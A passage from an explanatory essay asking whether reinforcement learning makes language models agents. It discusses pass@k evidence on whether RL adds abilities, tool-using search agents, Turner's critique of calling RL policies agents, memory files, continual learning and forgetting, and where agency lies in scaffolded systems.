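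An invented example with two problems shows why k matters. A base model solves one problem 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the RL model averages 45% and the base model 11%. With 128 attempts per problem, the RL model averages only about 50%, because it still never solves the second problem, while the base model averages about 96%.

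Yue and colleagues found such a crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

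Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, instead raised the success rate at every number of attempts. In these experiments, imitation extended what a model could do, while trial and error mostly narrowed it. This fits poorly with the expectation that new abilities come from a system's own trials.

The best-known opposing case comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, summarizes that side's claim that RL can discover genuinely new solutions, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would overtake the base model, so the two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The survey describes the dispute as unresolved.

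Later results partly support each side. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that during RL on a trillion-weight model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test, costing about three dollars, on a model with 14 billion weights. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this decisive, which is too strong, because in a set of 30 problems a fall of that size would be a single problem.

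The question changes when a model can use tools, because some problems then need information that the model can't get by rethinking. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, a model has to search for the director's name first and then for the nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with 7 billion weights on the same 200 questions, one by RL and another by imitating expert searches. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new two-step questions like this.

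| Model | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 77 |
| Trained by RL | 81 |
| Trained by imitation | 73 |

Here trial and error did better than imitation, the reverse of the distillation result. Nine questions were solvable only after RL and one only after imitation, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence that RL improved on the original model is weaker. After RL, the model could solve five new questions and could no longer solve one, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if the models were equally good. RL also slightly lowered the model's success rate on a single attempt, from 36.3% to 33.5%.

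Zhai and colleagues say both that RL expanded what the model could do and that it worked by reweighting strategies the model already had. These claims are consistent if "could do" means "would do in a realistic number of tries". A language model gives every token some probability, so strictly speaking it could produce any solution, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce the answer. Reweighting that raises a solution's chance from one in a million to one in ten therefore gives the model what is, for a user, a new ability.

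Neither answer settles whether RL makes a model an agent. Dretske's bird could already peck before it learned to peck at red pellets, and Räz's defender could always move both ways. Both learned which of their existing movements worked. If that counts as learning from one's own interaction, so does a model's getting better at selecting among things it could already do. The dispute over whether RL adds new abilities matters more for Byrnes's claim that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation. Yue and colleagues' results support him for the maths models of 2025, while the gains on searching count somewhat against him.

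### Is the finished policy an agent?

RL researchers habitually use the word "agent" for whatever training produces. Alex Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, objects that the word assumes something nobody has shown. A trained network with a sampling procedure is a policy, which may plan towards a goal or may only have a set of reflexes. Turner compares calling it an agent before finding out to a detective calling a suspect "criminal". The custom is not evidence that these policies are agents, since textbooks used the word by 1995, before anyone could study how RL shapes very large networks.

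Turner would rather ask which kinds of training make a given network more likely to plan. He sees only modest evidence that RL does. RL can reinforce behaviour that no person can demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but this may only mean that the feedback covers more situations. A policy's behaviour also affects its later training data, which might favour policies that make their own future success more likely. Turner leans towards thinking that RL trains a network to combine its abilities from pretraining in pursuit of goals, but he adds that a base model could seek power without any RL.

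One commenter gave a better reason for singling out RL. Prediction corrects a model on every token, which leaves little room for a goal that would lead it away from the training text. A reward at the end of a long task doesn't specify the steps in between, so a network has more use for an internal representation of its goal. Another commenter pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In theory it has the same optimum as RL from human feedback, yet people don't usually class it as RL. The reply was that the two methods are equivalent if developers keep drawing the pairs from the model's own latest answers. That seems right, and it suggests that the name of the method matters less than whether the model trains on the results of its own outputs.

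A reviewer of Turner's post accepted the warning but thought he took it too far. The reviewer defined an agent as something that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. An RL system arguably does all this during training, since its policy is a plan and running the policy carries it out. Once training ends, the policy may be useless in a different environment, so whether it is an agent by itself depends on whether it can do RL in context. Kenton and colleagues likewise attribute the agency of RL systems mostly to the training process.

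The reviewer thought it far from obvious that a policy could do this. It is more plausible today because frozen models work out the rules of unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3. RL² also shows how a simple training algorithm can produce a network that does its own learning. Turner's advice to examine a system before choosing the word still holds, but the best current models show more than reflexes.

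Training a policy and then freezing it also reflects the view that learning means finding a solution to a task, so nothing is lost by stopping once the solution is good enough. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this view among the field's unexamined assumptions and notes that learning could instead be treated as adaptation. If learning is adaptation, freezing the policy ends the learning and keeps only its result.

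### Memory in files

A scaffold can keep what a system learns in one run available in later runs without changing the model's weights. When the kitchen robot finds the plates, its model writes "plates: left-hand cupboard" in a file, and the next morning the scaffold adds the file to the model's input.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes this continuity in its definition of agentic systems. It defines them as systems that persist and accumulate experience, decide when to act without waiting for a request, pursue goals, and work in open environments that no complete model describes. A language model that keeps nothing between requests doesn't qualify. The same weights might qualify with a memory file, a standing goal and a timer that runs the model every hour. But a timer is easy to add and seems unlikely to contribute much agency, even if it helps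 the system meet the definition.

Whether a file meets the interaction criterion depends on where its contents came from. A robot that opened the cupboards and recorded what it found has learned from its own interaction, but a robot whose developer wrote it a floor plan has not. If someone swapped the files of two robots that had each recorded a different kitchen, each would look for plates in the wrong place.

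However, saved text contains only what the model wrote down, and it helps only if the model later reads the right entry and acts on it. Some skills are also hard to put into words. For example, a person could not learn to ride a bicycle just by reading everything a cyclist had written about balance.

Notes can also prolong self-delusion. A model that guesses on Monday that a shop opens at nine may save the opening time, then read it on Tuesday as an established fact. The remedy, which resembles the intervention rule, is to record in the note whether the model guessed the time or checked it, so that a later run can give it the right weight. If the model also records that it found the door locked at nine, the note achieves part of what Douglas and colleagues achieved by retraining.

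### Learning in the weights

In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) treat a system's ability to keep changing its weights while in use as part of genuine agency. Downes (2026), a writer on learning and technology, quotes their call for "continuous and endogenous" learning, which takes two forms. The system updates its weights from its experience in use, and it also trains on sequences of events that it imagines with its own model of the world.

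An agent can use imagined practice to work out what known facts imply, but not to discover new facts about the world. The robot that earned a reward by opening a door could have learned the value of walking down the corridor by simulating the walk instead of repeating it. Simulation couldn't have shown it that someone had since locked the door.

A long-standing problem with continued training is forgetting. Suppose a model has a single weight w, with a penalty of (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task moves w to 1. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 3, which raises the penalty on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both together would move w to 2, with a penalty of 1 on each. A large network may have some setting of its weights that suits both tasks perfectly, but training on the new task alone does not favor that setting over others that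 suit only the new task.

Recent experiments show that extra training can easily remove abilities. When Zhai and colleagues trained their model to imitate expert searches, it learned to solve three more two-step questions but could no longer solve seven that it had solved before. It also searched in fewer ways. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model tried about 40 different sequences of searches on average, while the imitation-trained model tried about 15. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts did not reduce this variety, and the resulting model tried about 45. A version with a small bonus for finding unfamiliar pages gained four questions and lost three, which suggests that rewarding exploration is not a simple fix.

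The researchers tested these models after fixed training runs. A system that kept learning in use would face the same losses, and nobody would be choosing its next task. If the levelling-off in *Ring-Zero* is typical, the system would also need new kinds of problem to keep improving. Results like these mostly show obstacles to continual learning, so it's too early to treat continually trained models as an established kind of system.

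It also matters what such a system learns from. If engineers attach continual RL to an imitator, its behaviour will gradually depend less on the people it copied and more on what the rewards favour. Some researchers hope instead for a purer imitator, which would copy people over months and so copy how they learn. Algorithm Distillation does this on a small scale. But an imitator would probably have to play about as many new games as AlphaZero did to continue the record of AlphaZero's improvement beyond its end. Its chess would then come from its own experience, even if its training was still imitation.

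### The model or the whole system

Xing and colleagues' main requirement is that a system's goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning all lie inside the system itself. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from tools and workflows that engineers have arranged around it, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise from within. By this standard, a frozen model with a goal in one file and its memories in another is only agentic.

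The demand combines two conditions, that a structure be inside the model and that it originate with the model, and a structure can meet one without the other. A goal that a company trains into the weights by RL is inside the model even though the company chose it, while a routine that a model works out for itself and saves to disk originates with the model but is stored outside the weights. The design proposed in *Critique of Agent Model* includes a world model that engineers train separately, so being part of one network can't be what makes a structure internal. Origin looks like the better criterion, and it brings the view close to Räz's, which holds that a mechanism is a system's own if the system acquired it by learning.

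A model's weights alone are not a good candidate for an agent. A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that a policy is a mathematical function, which can't do anything until a machine runs it with real inputs and outputs. Even the strictest view therefore has to include some of what surrounds the model in the agent. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* argues that the parts of an agent needn't sit in one subsystem, although parts that developed together should work better than an arbitrary mix, as experience with bureaucracies suggests. Keeping everything in one trained model may therefore be good engineering but not a requirement for agency.

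It would be just as hasty to treat every scaffolded product as one large agent, because in some of them an engineer's script decides each step and the model only fills in the wording. Replacing parts of a system is one way to find where its aims are. If a different model takes over the same files and continues the same project, the project was in the files. The aim was in the weights if the original model gradually returns to its old project after someone rewrites the files.

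Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish three things that people tend to conflate: the model's competence, how well the surrounding software integrates it, and how much authority the deployment grants it. A very competent model with no permissions can do less than a mediocre one with access to a bank account. Authority affects how much harm a system could do, but not whether it is an agent, just as a prisoner has very little authority but is still an agent.

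Moving goals into the model would also have a drawback. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe, partly because people can read the goals that such a system keeps in its files. Xing and colleagues count keeping goals outside the model as a shortfall in agency, but on this argument it is reassuring, provided that the files actually determine what the system does.

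### The cases side by side

The table adds two systems to the four running cases. It assumes that the frozen models in the third and fifth rows had no RL, the RL-trained model now runs frozen with tools, and the continually trained model updates its weights from the results of its own actions. "Would adapt" is Kenton and colleagues' test, and "closed loop" means that the system's outputs affect its later inputs from outside. Entries other than a plain yes or no depend on a disputed point.

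| Case | Has learned | Is learning | Can learn | Would adapt | Closed loop | Self-maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model continuing a story | No | No | In context, if anything answers | No | Only with its own text | No |
| Network copying chess moves | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Frozen language model with tools | Within a run | In context | In context | If it sees the change | Yes | No |
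| Model trained further by RL | Yes | In context | In context | If it sees the change | Yes | No |
| Frozen model with lasting memory | Through notes | In context and through notes | In context and through notes | If it sees the change | Yes | No |
| Continually trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the reward follows the change | Yes | Perhaps its habits |

Anyone who accepts learning in context, or through saved notes, can read those entries as "yes". Xing and colleagues would read them as "no", because the weights stay the same. On Räz's argument, the answer depends on what the system learns. A note about how to search an unfamiliar kitchen more plausibly satisfies him than a note about where the plates are, because it gives the system part of the mechanism behind its behaviour rather than just a fact.

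The base model can learn in context only if something responds to its output. Otherwise only its own words return to it, so it is doubtful whether this counts as a loop. Once someone connects its output to a tool, it becomes the third case.

An RL-trained model most clearly passes this test in environments like those it trained in. If it was rewarded only for solving maths problems, it has learned nothing first-hand about using a shopping website.

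*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a functional agent to represent how its actions relate to outcomes and to change its behaviour when that relation changes, so that it keeps serving its objective. A thermostat has no such representation, since its designers built the physics of heating into it. A frozen language model can represent the relation in context, although its policy as a function of the whole history stays fixed. The continually trained model's policy does change, but it may change in a way that doesn't serve the objective. If giving checkmate came to lose the game, and the training program went on rewarding it, training would make the model lose more often.

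No system in the table keeps itself in existence. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) call systems built on language models "agentic" and keep the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves. The continually trained model is marked "perhaps" only because Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a network of habits can maintain itself. This model's behavior changes its weights, which shape its later behavior, so a practice could survive because the model keeps exercising it. But as long as a company sets the reward, most of the model's practices will survive because the company wants them to.
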